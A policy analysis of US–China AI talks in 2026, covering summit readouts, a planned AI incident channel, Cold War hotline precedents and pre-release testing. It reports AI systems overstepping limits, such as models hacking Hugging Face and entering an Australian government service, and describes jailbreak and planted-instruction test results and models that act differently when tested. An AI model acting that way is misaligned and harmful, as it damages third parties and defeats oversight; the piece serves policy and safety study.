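The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CBS News reported. China's list, published the same day in Beijing, and Xinhua's readout of the Shenzhen summit two months later both use "AI" throughout. Xi may have agreed only that Americans could use the new term, or Chinese officials may have decided to ignore it.

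The Korea Times reported that Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound "fake". He has said that all American government documents will use his preferred term. His complaint applies less well to the Chinese term, 人工智能, because its first half means "made by people" and hardly suggests fakery.

Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean all AI, including ordinary chatbots. Most researchers use it more narrowly, for something beyond the systems that companies have released. This roughly matches the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

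If an escaped Chinese AI agent hacked an American hospital, that would be an AI incident under the Chinese text and an SI incident in Trump's sense. It would not be an SI incident in the researchers' sense, because an agent can be good at hacking without surpassing people at nearly everything. An official who wanted to avoid an embarrassing call could use the narrower meaning as an excuse. The same ambiguity affects Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting, which concerned military decisions that "SI" makes. Trump's sense includes a program that picks targets today, while the researchers' sense may not cover any weapon now in service.

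Negotiators could resolve the difference between "super intelligence" and "AI" with one sentence defining them as the same thing. The matching passages in the September texts suggest that they already treat the terms that way. The name would become a serious obstacle only if one government wanted to get out of a commitment. It may also affect what the talks cover. A "super intelligence" dialogue sounds like one about machines escaping human control, a danger that Chinese officials in Geneva dismissed as academic, while "AI" gives Beijing more room to raise development and access to technology.

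### Trump on guardrails and Xi on human control

On the morning of 24 September, before he met Xi, Trump posted that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also," according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Four days earlier, his Treasury secretary had proposed a new mechanism to the Chinese.

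The two positions are compatible if "guardrails" means limits on what companies may build. Trump objects to slowing American developers down because China might catch up, and a telephone line or an exchange of views between governments does not slow them down. But his refusal limits what Bessent can offer. If the governments learned through the channel that a certain kind of agent kept escaping, the obvious next step would be a joint rule on testing or releasing such agents, which Trump has already ruled out.

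At the White House summit, Xi said that China and the United States had the "capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and to keep its development "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026). The newspaper took this as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries. It also noted that the two leaders had never before jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

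Trump may still have been partly right about China's position. Xi named no boundary, and China's own list of the summit's agreements does not include human control. Chinese officials had also resisted limits on what models can do, so the two governments may have been closer on that issue in September than their leaders' speeches suggest.

China's practice also shows how flexible the phrase is. For civilian AI, the state has focused on controlling companies and content. Since August 2023, a developer has had to pass a security assessment and register with regulators before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. An official standard from 2024 lists 31 risks for these assessments, mainly to do with politics, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. A voluntary framework that Chinese authorities published in September 2025 discusses loss of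 human control over AI. But the binding rules give the government control over a model's output to the public, which is different from assurance that people can stop the model.

The drone swarm with a single supervisor and China's abstention on nuclear command show a sharper contrast in military matters. Neither contradicts Xi, because he did not say what kind of control he meant or whether he was talking about weapons.

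### Shenzhen, 19 November

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC on the day of the Shenzhen summit. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence, shared a strong interest in it and thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails, but had not gone into what "minimum" meant. The headline therefore overstates the interview, in which Trump described a shared opinion with no specific terms yet.

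It was still a change from September, when he wanted no guardrails, and a return to roughly what he had said in May. He was also speaking to different audiences. At the meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that brought him to Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026) and warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). His remarks leave room for an understanding with Beijing, but not for rules that other countries would help write.

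In Xinhua's readout, Xi proposes that the two countries strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The readout does not mention guardrails or report a reply from Trump. It describes one new agreement, to "map out an action plan" for the relationship of strategic stability.

In arms control, strategic stability usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons, even in a crisis. Trump and Xi use the term for the whole relationship, including trade, so an action plan under that name does not have to cover nuclear weapons or AI. But Xi told Trump that the key was "concrete action" to carry out what they had already agreed. If negotiators take that literally, the plan could set dates and name officials for the AI dialogue. Xinhua mentions no deadline for the plan.

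The next day, Bessent told CNBC that an agreement to involve humans in military decisions was among the trip's major achievements, AsiaOne reported. This is hard to reconcile with Trump's interview, because such a rule would be an obvious minimum guardrail, and Trump had said that they had not defined any. The presidents may have discussed the military separately, or Xi may have repeated his usual phrase about human control and Bessent may have taken it to cover the armed forces.

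The second explanation fits the Chinese readout better, since Beijing could easily have published a principle it had already endorsed at Lima. But the Chinese readout of the Lima meeting also left out military AI, which a Foreign Ministry overview included a few hours later. The Shenzhen omission is therefore a reason to doubt Bessent's account, but it doesn't prove he was mistaken. A matching statement from the Chinese Foreign Ministry would settle the question.

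### The exchange due in November

The September texts promised another exchange on AI by the end of November. The Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 had forecast in a headline that AI safety talks would restart in Shenzhen. On 10 November, Bessent was still describing what he expected from the dialogue. Neither Xinhua's readout of the summit nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions a session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials met separately that month.

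The promised exchange may have been the presidents' own conversation in Shenzhen. In September, The Korea Times had taken the American wording to refer to that summit. On that reading, both governments kept their word, because Trump and Xi did discuss AI there. The Chinese wording fits this reading less well, because the Chinese text mentions the next exchange immediately after the agreement to establish the AI Dialogue. The ABC News report also fits it less well, because it described an AI-specific dialogue scheduled for November.

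Two presidents can agree in a few minutes that AI is important, but they cannot compare lists of incidents, decide who should answer a call at night or go through each other's definitions of "super intelligence". If the only exchange in November was the one between Trump and Xi, the working dialogue has met once, in New York, just as the Biden-era dialogue met once, in Geneva.

### What changed after Lima

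The 2026 summits added procedures that the Lima statement lacked, but the principles agreed at Lima became harder to find.

| Subject | Lima, November 2024 | Washington, September 2026 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks between officials | Both sides praise the earlier talks; no new date | A named dialogue, with its next exchange due by or in November | Xi calls for more communication |
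| Incidents | Nothing | A channel, still to be established | No details in Xinhua's readout |
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | Human control, in both governments' texts | Absent from both passages on AI | Absent from Xinhua's readout and Bessent's reported remarks |
| Military AI | "Prudent and responsible", in the White House readout and China's overview | Absent from both passages on AI | Human involvement, according to Bessent |
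| Human control of AI in general | Nothing | In Xi's remarks only | In Xi's remarks only |

The channel is the clearest gain, because Biden and Xi never agreed on one and each government has now committed to it in its own published text. The dialogue is a smaller advance, because Biden and Xi had already promised talks between governments at Woodside. The September texts improve on that promise mainly by setting a month for the next exchange, and they do not oblige either government to continue after it.

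China's September list mentions nuclear weapons only in an item about Iran. The list's closing sentence, on the military crisis memorandum, does not mention AI. In the three-way declaration that Putin joined in Shenzhen, the countries promised talks on nuclear risks, which could give the United States and China another place to discuss human control of nuclear decisions.

The three summits produced no joint restatement of the Lima commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The omission does not cancel the commitment, which neither government has withdrawn, and the Trump administration has told other countries that it will keep a human in the loop. Trump also had a political reason not to repeat a sentence that Biden had negotiated. But a political commitment between rivals depends partly on repetition, because officials know that a promise still applies when new leaders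 restate it. Without a joint restatement, Chinese and American planners have less reason to assume that the other government considers the promise mutual.

Bessent's version of the military understanding, if Beijing confirmed it, would be broader than anything in the Lima statement about who decides. But it would also be weaker, because Bessent said only that humans should be involved in decisions that SI makes, while the leaders at Lima affirmed human control of a decision. An officer who approves every target after a glance is involved in the decisions but has little control over them.

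### Putting AI in the hands of finance officials

Bessent and He led the New York exchange because they had a working relationship from the 2025 trade talks. Both also had direct access to their presidents. The officials who led the Geneva delegations could not easily have turned a Sunday proposal into a presidential agreement by Friday.

Finance ministries also have relevant experience with failures that start in one company, spread across borders within hours and get worse when governments hide them. An official dealing with an escaped AI agent would need to know whom to call and what she can reveal about the firm involved, much as a bank regulator does when she learns of a problem abroad. Banks are also likely targets of AI-assisted attacks.

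Economic contacts may also survive disputes better than diplomatic and military ones. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled or suspended eight forms of cooperation with the United States, including talks between military commanders and negotiations on climate change, but no economic talks. So a dialogue run by He might survive the next dispute over Taiwan better than one run by generals or diplomats.

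It would be more exposed to a dispute over trade. The September summit extended the tariff truce by only two months, and negotiators in Shenzhen did not finish the planned tariff cuts. Analysts expected these issues, new American chip restrictions and political changes in Washington to test the truce, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

Combining AI with trade can make both governments willing to accept a duty to report AI incidents, but the duty then lasts only as long as the tariff deal. Invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose the duty is worth 3 to Washington and −1 to Beijing, and lower tariffs are worth 2 to Beijing and −1 to Washington. Each government would refuse the part that leaves it worse off, but both would accept the package, which is worth 2 to Washington and 1 to Beijing. If the tariff deal has an 80% chance of surviving each year, the package has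 about a 51% chance of lasting three years (0.8³). A separate AI agreement with a 95% chance of surviving each year would have about an 86% chance (0.95³).

There is no public sign that Bessent and He made such a bargain. China's list treats the trade consultations and the AI dialogue as separate items, although its Commerce Ministry had described the New York exchange as part of the consultations. Keeping them apart on paper makes it easier for Beijing to continue one if the other fails, but it also gives up the chance to obtain a firmer AI commitment in return for a trade concession.

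Bessent is not a neutral go-between on AI. In the CNBC interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and he defended limits on Chinese access to chips abroad. AsiaOne reported that he also had to play down differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. Chinese officials who discuss an AI accident with Bessent's team have to consider whether the US will use the information to justify new export controls.

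The arrangement is weakest on military AI. Finance officials can pass on a presidential principle, but only the two militaries can rewrite a targeting procedure or say which weapons it covers. Neither government specified in September which ministry would lead the AI Dialogue, so they could bring in defence officials without renegotiating the text.

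## How a US–China channel for AI incidents would work

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel, but neither government has published a procedure for using it, and American officials have described it only in outline. Bessent proposed a notification mechanism on 20 September and presented it as a line of communication rather than a treaty (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Greer said the talks excluded export controls on chips, which Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen.

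A week after both governments published their agreement, Bessent said in an interview that he still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would accept it (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). The most likely explanation is that the two sides had agreed to have a line but had not agreed on any duty to use it. On 10 November, he said that either government would be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*).

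That description leaves out some likely cases. In the interview Brown reported, Bessent said Chinese officials had begun to take the danger of their own models seriously partly because Kimi, Moonshot's model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. In that case, an American company held the evidence of a Chinese model's failure. If each government warned only about its own models, Washington would have had no reason to use the channel, and Beijing may not have known there was anything to report.

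### What nobody has specified

Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the Shenzhen summit. They also do not specify a deadline for a warning or what it should contain.

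The fullest list of open questions is in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. People involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told the account that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specifics in November. They would first need a shared way of classifying and grading AI risks, including what makes a risk "major" and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. Then they would have to decide which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and what should happen to a side that does not report. The account argues that without reports there will be no record of cases showing how the risks develop.

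Consequences for failing to report would go well beyond anything in the September texts. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the channel as a confidence-building measure, with no enforcement or verification. Chinese officials were wary of earlier American proposals, so it is odd that a stricter idea appeared in Chinese state media. One possible reason is that most publicly known incidents of 2026 involved American models, so a duty to report would for now fall mainly on Washington. The account may also have been testing an idea that Beijing has not adopted.

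### What made the Cold War lines useful

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. Each side wrote in its own language, translators worked from a written text, and both sides had time to think before answering. Operators sent test messages every hour to find any faults before a crisis.

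In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, President Lyndon Johnson used the Washington–Moscow hotline to explain why American aircraft were suddenly flying towards the fighting. An AI warning would likewise explain an alarming event before the other side drew its own conclusions. The two powers used the hotline dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks, and in 1983 the American defence secretary called it "invaluable in major crises".

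Officials also need rules for when to use a hotline. The United States and the Soviet Union added some in an agreement on nuclear accidents in September 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Each also promised to notify the other if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create such a risk. The owner of the weapon had to try to make it harmless. The AI channel has no comparable threshold for notification, deadline or first duty for the side at fault.

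The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 dealt with events that were more common and less serious. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other so closely that some collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear, use agreed signals and not aim guns at each other's ships in mock attacks. The navies reported incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them. The meetings got little publicity, and the people who attended knew how ships behave. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when Washington cut many other contacts. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a yearly meeting at which engineers from both countries reviewed the past year's escapes and intrusions.

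In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres, one in each capital, which exchange notifications under arms control agreements around the clock. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) sees them as a useful but limited model for AI. The staff send short messages in a fixed format, and she argues that agreeing on a format would make Washington and Beijing think through technical and organisational questions that they have so far avoided. Routine traffic also gives the staff practice. In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the link to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia against interfering in the American election, so a similar line for AI may also carry accusations.

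Al-Sayed thinks the model's main limit is that each state was reporting its own actions. A government knows when it is about to launch a missile, but it may not know that a company's AI agent has broken into a foreign network. Several of the 2026 incidents became public only because the companies reported them.

### Calls that Beijing did not answer

China and the United States have had direct channels since 1998. That January, their defence ministers signed a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. In April, the foreign ministers announced a secure telephone link between the presidents, according to War on the Rocks. The two defence ministries added their own telephone link in 2008.

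The lines exist, but they have often failed when Washington wanted them most.

| Year | Event | What happened to the call |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | A Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collide | The Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
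| 2016 | A Chinese vessel seizes an American underwater drone | The crew acknowledged American radio messages, then ignored them |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | China left the defence link unused |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart |

The first three accounts come from War on the Rocks. Another weakness of the defence link is that officials need 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. In that time, an AI agent that copies itself from server to server could spread to a thousand networks.

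In February 2023, Beijing refused a call from Washington as a protest, not because of a problem with the equipment. A Chinese defence spokesman said that Washington had acted irresponsibly by using force against what China called a civilian airship, and so had not created the right atmosphere for the two militaries to talk. Chinese officers have also long argued that crisis lines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, and they want those operations to stop. A Chinese officer who answers the phone before the Party leadership has decided what happened also risks his career.

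The researcher Tong Zhao gives a more hopeful reading in the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024). He observes that China tends to use multilateral meetings for publicity and private bilateral channels for substantive talks, especially when it is worried about escalation. The unanswered calls are consistent with this if Beijing was angry on those occasions but did not expect a war.

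China would have reason to use the channel in some AI incidents and to stay silent in others. Silence can help China deter American patrols, but if an AI agent escaped from an American company, China would gain nothing from silence and would need the technical details. If the agent had shut down a Chinese hospital and the public blamed America, though, Chinese leaders might feel the pressure they felt in 1999. The channel would be most likely to work for incidents that few people had heard about.

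Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, use the maritime consultations as their model. They find that Washington and Beijing can keep up a dialogue on shared risks if the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both see some value in attending. The record supports a modest version of this, because the consultations resumed after a political crisis but were unavailable during it. Beijing cancelled them after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the two sides resumed them in April 2024.

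### The military memorandum

The US and Chinese militaries promised in September to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention. ABC News noted that the Chinese statement announcing this commitment gave few details. Xinhua's readout of the Shenzhen summit eight weeks later reported no signing, so the memorandum was apparently still unfinished.

A useful agreement would shorten the 48-hour period, name the officers who must answer and require them to answer even when relations are bad. That last requirement would be the hardest to secure, because Beijing has repeatedly refused to answer as a form of protest and would have to give that up.

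Negotiators will also have to decide which line to use for which accident. A collision with an uncrewed patrol boat clearly belongs on the military line and a leak at a software company on the AI channel, but a civilian AI agent that entered a military network could belong on either. American and Chinese experts in an unofficial dialogue warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, each government might have only minutes to judge whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reported that their proposals included a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. Nobody has said whether the September channel is meant to be that hotline.

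### One attack, step by step

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for developers around the world. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Roytburg reported that the team used an open model from China against the attack instead.

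The attacker and the victim were both American, so the US government could treat the attack as a domestic matter. If the same models had broken into a Chinese company that hosts AI models, the warning would have had to pass through the following steps.

| Step | What has to happen | Is there a known rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | OpenAI notices that its models are inside someone else's systems | No US–China rule |
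| Notice to government | OpenAI tells officials in Washington | No federal duty known; California requires some reports to a state office |
| Attribution | Officials establish which model did it and whether anyone ordered it | No shared standard of evidence |
| Decision to warn | Someone decides that the incident is serious enough | No threshold, deadline or named official |
| Message | The United States tells China what happened | No format or list of contents |
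| Reading | Chinese officials decide whether to believe it | No way to check it |
| Response | China protects its systems and asks questions; OpenAI stops the models | No duties for either side |

The victim may well detect the intrusion first. Under rules in force since November 2025, Chinese operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cyber incidents within an hour, and most other operators must do so within four hours. American developers can be much slower, and Al-Sayed notes that some of the 2026 breaches came to light only months later. Beijing could therefore be investigating an attack from American servers before Washington knew about it. The first message through the channel might then be a question from China, but Bessent has described only alerts from the side whose model caused the incident.

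OpenAI would probably tell the government, but it might delay. Even the government's reviews of new models are voluntary, though the administration reserves the right to intervene, Brown reported. California's law on frontier models gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, and an intrusion into a software company might not hurt anyone. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that his state could move before the federal government and build trust with China. But a state office that receives reports has no authority to pass them to Beijing.

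Attribution is easier for the developer than for anyone else. OpenAI should be able to tell from its records which model sent which commands and whether an employee had asked for them. Chinese investigators would see only rented servers and a pattern of commands. If the victim had used a model to defend itself, as Hugging Face did, the logs would contain activity from two models, one American and one Chinese, and a hurried investigator could mistake the defender for a second attacker. With an open-weight model, there may be no records at all. When an attacker used a tool running on a DeepSeek model against South Korean banks that autumn, DeepSeek was no more able to monitor the attack than the banks were.

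An official must then decide whether to send a warning based on a company's incomplete account. The official has reasons to wait, since the company's lawyers will worry about lawsuits and the intelligence agencies may not want to reveal what they can see inside Chinese networks. But if the official waits for certainty, the warning will be accurate but late. The 1971 agreement settled this by including "unexplained" incidents, so that a government had to give notice before it understood what had happened.

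### How Beijing would read the warning

A reassuring message is evidence of innocence only if a guilty government would be less likely to send it than an innocent one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese investigators have found an American model in a company's network. Before any message arrives, they put the chance that Washington ordered the attack at 20%. The table gives their estimate afterwards, depending on how often they think Washington sends warnings.

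| Chinese belief about American warnings | Chance of a deliberate attack after a warning | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| Sent after 80% of accidents and 20% of attacks | 6% | 50% |
| Sent after 80% of both, because attackers use them as cover | 20% | 20% |
| Sent after 40% of accidents, because companies often report late, and 20% of attacks | 11% | 25% |

In the first row, the channel works. A warning nearly eliminates suspicion, but silence increases it, because an innocent government would usually have called. Without a channel, silence would have left the investigators' suspicion at 20%.

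The danger is confusing the first row with the third. If American companies often report late but Beijing assumes that they report promptly, Chinese officials will put the chance of an attack at 50% after an innocent silence, when it should be 25%. If domestic reporting is weak, a channel can therefore make an accident look more like an attack than it would have without one. Al-Sayed also argues, for different reasons, that the risk reduction model is pointless unless governments regulate the companies too. Without such regulation, Washington could at least tell Beijing how little American companies are required to report.

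Al-Sayed points out that because military and civilian networks overlap, an AI agent attacking ordinary infrastructure might reach systems that also serve nuclear forces. Al-Sayed also notes that American policy since 2022 leaves open the possibility of a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects.

### False and self-serving warnings

A false warning can do damage even when it is an honest mistake. If OpenAI misread its records and the US government passed the error on, a Chinese bank might disconnect its payment systems for a day to fight a nonexistent intruder. After two or three such alarms, the officials who receive them would start to wait for confirmation before acting, which would delay their response to a real incident.

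A government could also lie. State hackers could release an agent on purpose, and their government could then report an accidental escape. It could give the victim a list of servers to check that left out one from which the hackers were still copying files. Or it could offer help and ask for the victim's logs, which would show where the victim's defences were weak. Even an honest sender has a problem, because a description detailed enough to stop an attack may also be enough to repeat it.

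Commercial motives are harder to rule out. According to Brown, Bessent also said in his interview that Chinese open models are nearly as powerful as American ones, lack guardrails and can go anywhere in the world. He may be right, but a Chinese official who received a warning from his department about one of those models would have to ask whether Bessent wanted to prevent an attack or discourage customers from using the model.

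Negotiators can make lying less useful without requiring inspections. A notice could list the times of the intrusion and the addresses the agent used, which the recipient can check against its own records without sending anything back. The sender could also say when the developer will shut the agent off. If the attack then stops everywhere, the recipient learns that this part of the notice was true. It still does not learn whether somebody ordered the attack, but a deliberate attacker who kept the promise would lose whatever access the notice disclosed. Nobody can promise such a shutdown for an open-weight model running on a stranger's computers.

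### Thresholds, habits and small exchanges

Outside experts disagree mainly over what to build first. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists for starting with definitions. He cites US–Soviet contacts during the Cold War as an example of crisis communication, but argues that the United States and China have not agreed which incidents call for a warning or how to react to one. One side could therefore mistake a technical event for an attack, according to EconoTimes's summary of his article.

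Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency forces them to. Kyle Chan of Brookings would start smaller, with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hinder even those, EconoTimes reported.

LaRoche has identified the more urgent gap, which is the lack of an agreed definition. The US and China have held many meetings and have several working phone lines, but these did not help on the worst days. A definition would at least give officials on either side a reason to call regardless of the political mood. But the two governments are unlikely to write a good one without first comparing some real cases, which is the sort of limited exchange Chan has in mind. The Hugging Face attack would be a good first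 case, since it is over and already public.

Public health rules offer a model for defining a reportable AI incident. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) recommends the comparison in general terms. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every state, a government that learns of an outbreak assesses whether it is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of its assessment. Officials could ask nearly the same questions about an escaped AI agent without first agreeing on what "super intelligence" means.

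The regulations also show what discourages governments from reporting. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and their government announced it promptly. Within days the United States and many other countries banned travellers from southern Africa. A Chinese official deciding whether to report a failure at Moonshot or Z.AI would likewise expect new export controls. A promise not to use notices as grounds for sanctions would help, but neither government has offered one.

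### What the company heads asked the Security Council for

On 23 September 2026, the day Xi arrived in Washington, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face addressed the UN Security Council. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that governments start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI also called for fast, shared reporting of incidents, according to Roytburg.

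Amodei put the alert system last, after verification. Within days, Trump and Xi agreed on an alert channel but left verification out. Starting with alerts is easier because a warning doesn't require access to anyone's laboratory, but if verification came first, governments would know how far to believe a warning.

A global system would also cover countries that a bilateral channel leaves out. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. The September agreement does not require the United States or China to contact Australia about such an incident. 玉渊谭天 also wants more countries to have a say in the discussion, which fits China's wider campaign for an international system.

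The companies have their own interests. Roytburg observed that a few rich companies can most easily meet extensive testing and verification requirements, and Delangue told the Council that he worried more about a handful of companies and countries controlling AI than about powerful AI itself. Incident reporting is less open to this objection than licensing or testing would be, because a small developer can report an incident by telephone as easily as a large one.

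In the week before the summit, OpenAI had also called on governments and operators of critical infrastructure worldwide to set up secure channels for sharing threats and vulnerabilities, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Those channels would include the people who run power grids and hospitals. Under the channel that Trump and Xi agreed on, a warning about an agent inside a Chinese hospital would go from the company to Washington, then to Beijing, and then to the hospital, and officials at each stage could delay it.

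## Sharing safety research and checking rules on advanced models

An incident channel is useful only after a model has caused trouble. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the Shenzhen summit, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. He added that an idea now adopted as US policy stands in the way.

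Bessent's agenda also covers the period before release. The Straits Times reported that he expected the two sides to exchange testing methods and best practices for keeping human judgment "firmly in command of this technology". But hearing about a good practice does not oblige a government to adopt it, so the exchange would not create the duties Abiri was asking about.

### Duties before release

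Each country already has part of such a duty. China requires security assessments for influential chatbots, but these mostly cover politics, discrimination and consumer harm. US government testers check whether models can help with cyberattacks and weapons, but they depend on companies to volunteer their models. A joint standard could make tests for these dangers compulsory in both countries. Trump would then have to accept mandatory testing, and Beijing would have to make its companies test for dangers that its officials dismissed in Geneva as academic.

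In a weaker version, the two governments would agree only that developers must run certain tests and record the results before release. Each government would decide what happens to a model that does badly. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

"Human judgment" is easier to test in a civilian agent than in a weapon. A developer could require a person's approval before an agent deletes records, moves a large sum of money or changes the settings of a power grid. Testers could then give the agent a task that it can finish faster by skipping the approval, and count how often it skips it. Each government could run this test on its own companies' models without exchanging them.

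The two countries also share an interest in keeping dangerous capabilities from criminals and terrorists. During the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said they would set up a protocol of best practices to stop non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). That protocol does not appear in the September texts on AI.

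Specialists disagree about how far the talks can go. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered an October discussion at Brookings. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recommended technical exchanges on topics such as building test environments that a model cannot escape and testing models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said that arms control was the wrong framework for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such a negotiation. He argued that standards and guidelines are more realistic.

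In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). The institute recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and prepare ways to verify them.

### Who would do the work

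The obvious American participant is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024, before Trump's officials renamed the center, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to their new models before release. CAISI also helps write voluntary standards but can't block a release. The Commerce Department runs the export controls, so a Chinese laboratory that answered CAISI's questions would be giving information to the department that blacklisted Z.AI.

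China has no single counterpart to CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, presented in Paris in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. The association gives foreign institutes a point of contact, but its members do the testing and the internet regulator has the legal power. An agreement between CAISI and the association would therefore not bind the officials who approve Chinese chatbots.

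Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites a set that CAICT published in 2024, with 17 companies as the first signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei. They promised, among other things, to maintain safety teams and to test their models before release by attacking them. Earlier, in May 2024, Zhipu (now Z.AI) joined American companies in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each signatory promised to publish, by February 2025, the thresholds at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, but Zhipu missed the deadline.

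The voluntary framework that Chinese authorities revised in September 2025 matches American concerns more closely than China's binding rules do. It covers loss of control, the danger that models will spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the particular risks of open models. An American negotiator could ask Beijing to require tests based on the framework, which Chinese officials would find easier to accept than a list of tests drawn up abroad.

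### How the models compare in published tests

In the best-known comparison, published in the autumn of 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on that DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were working on.

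DeepSeek gave a milder account that September, in material accompanying its paper in *Nature*. In the company's own tests, R1 alone was about as safe as an older version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer with DeepSeek's filters. Both accounts can be accurate, because CAISI ran downloaded models on its own machines without those filters, as anyone who downloads the model can do. An agreed test would have to specify whether it covers the model alone or the full service, including filters.

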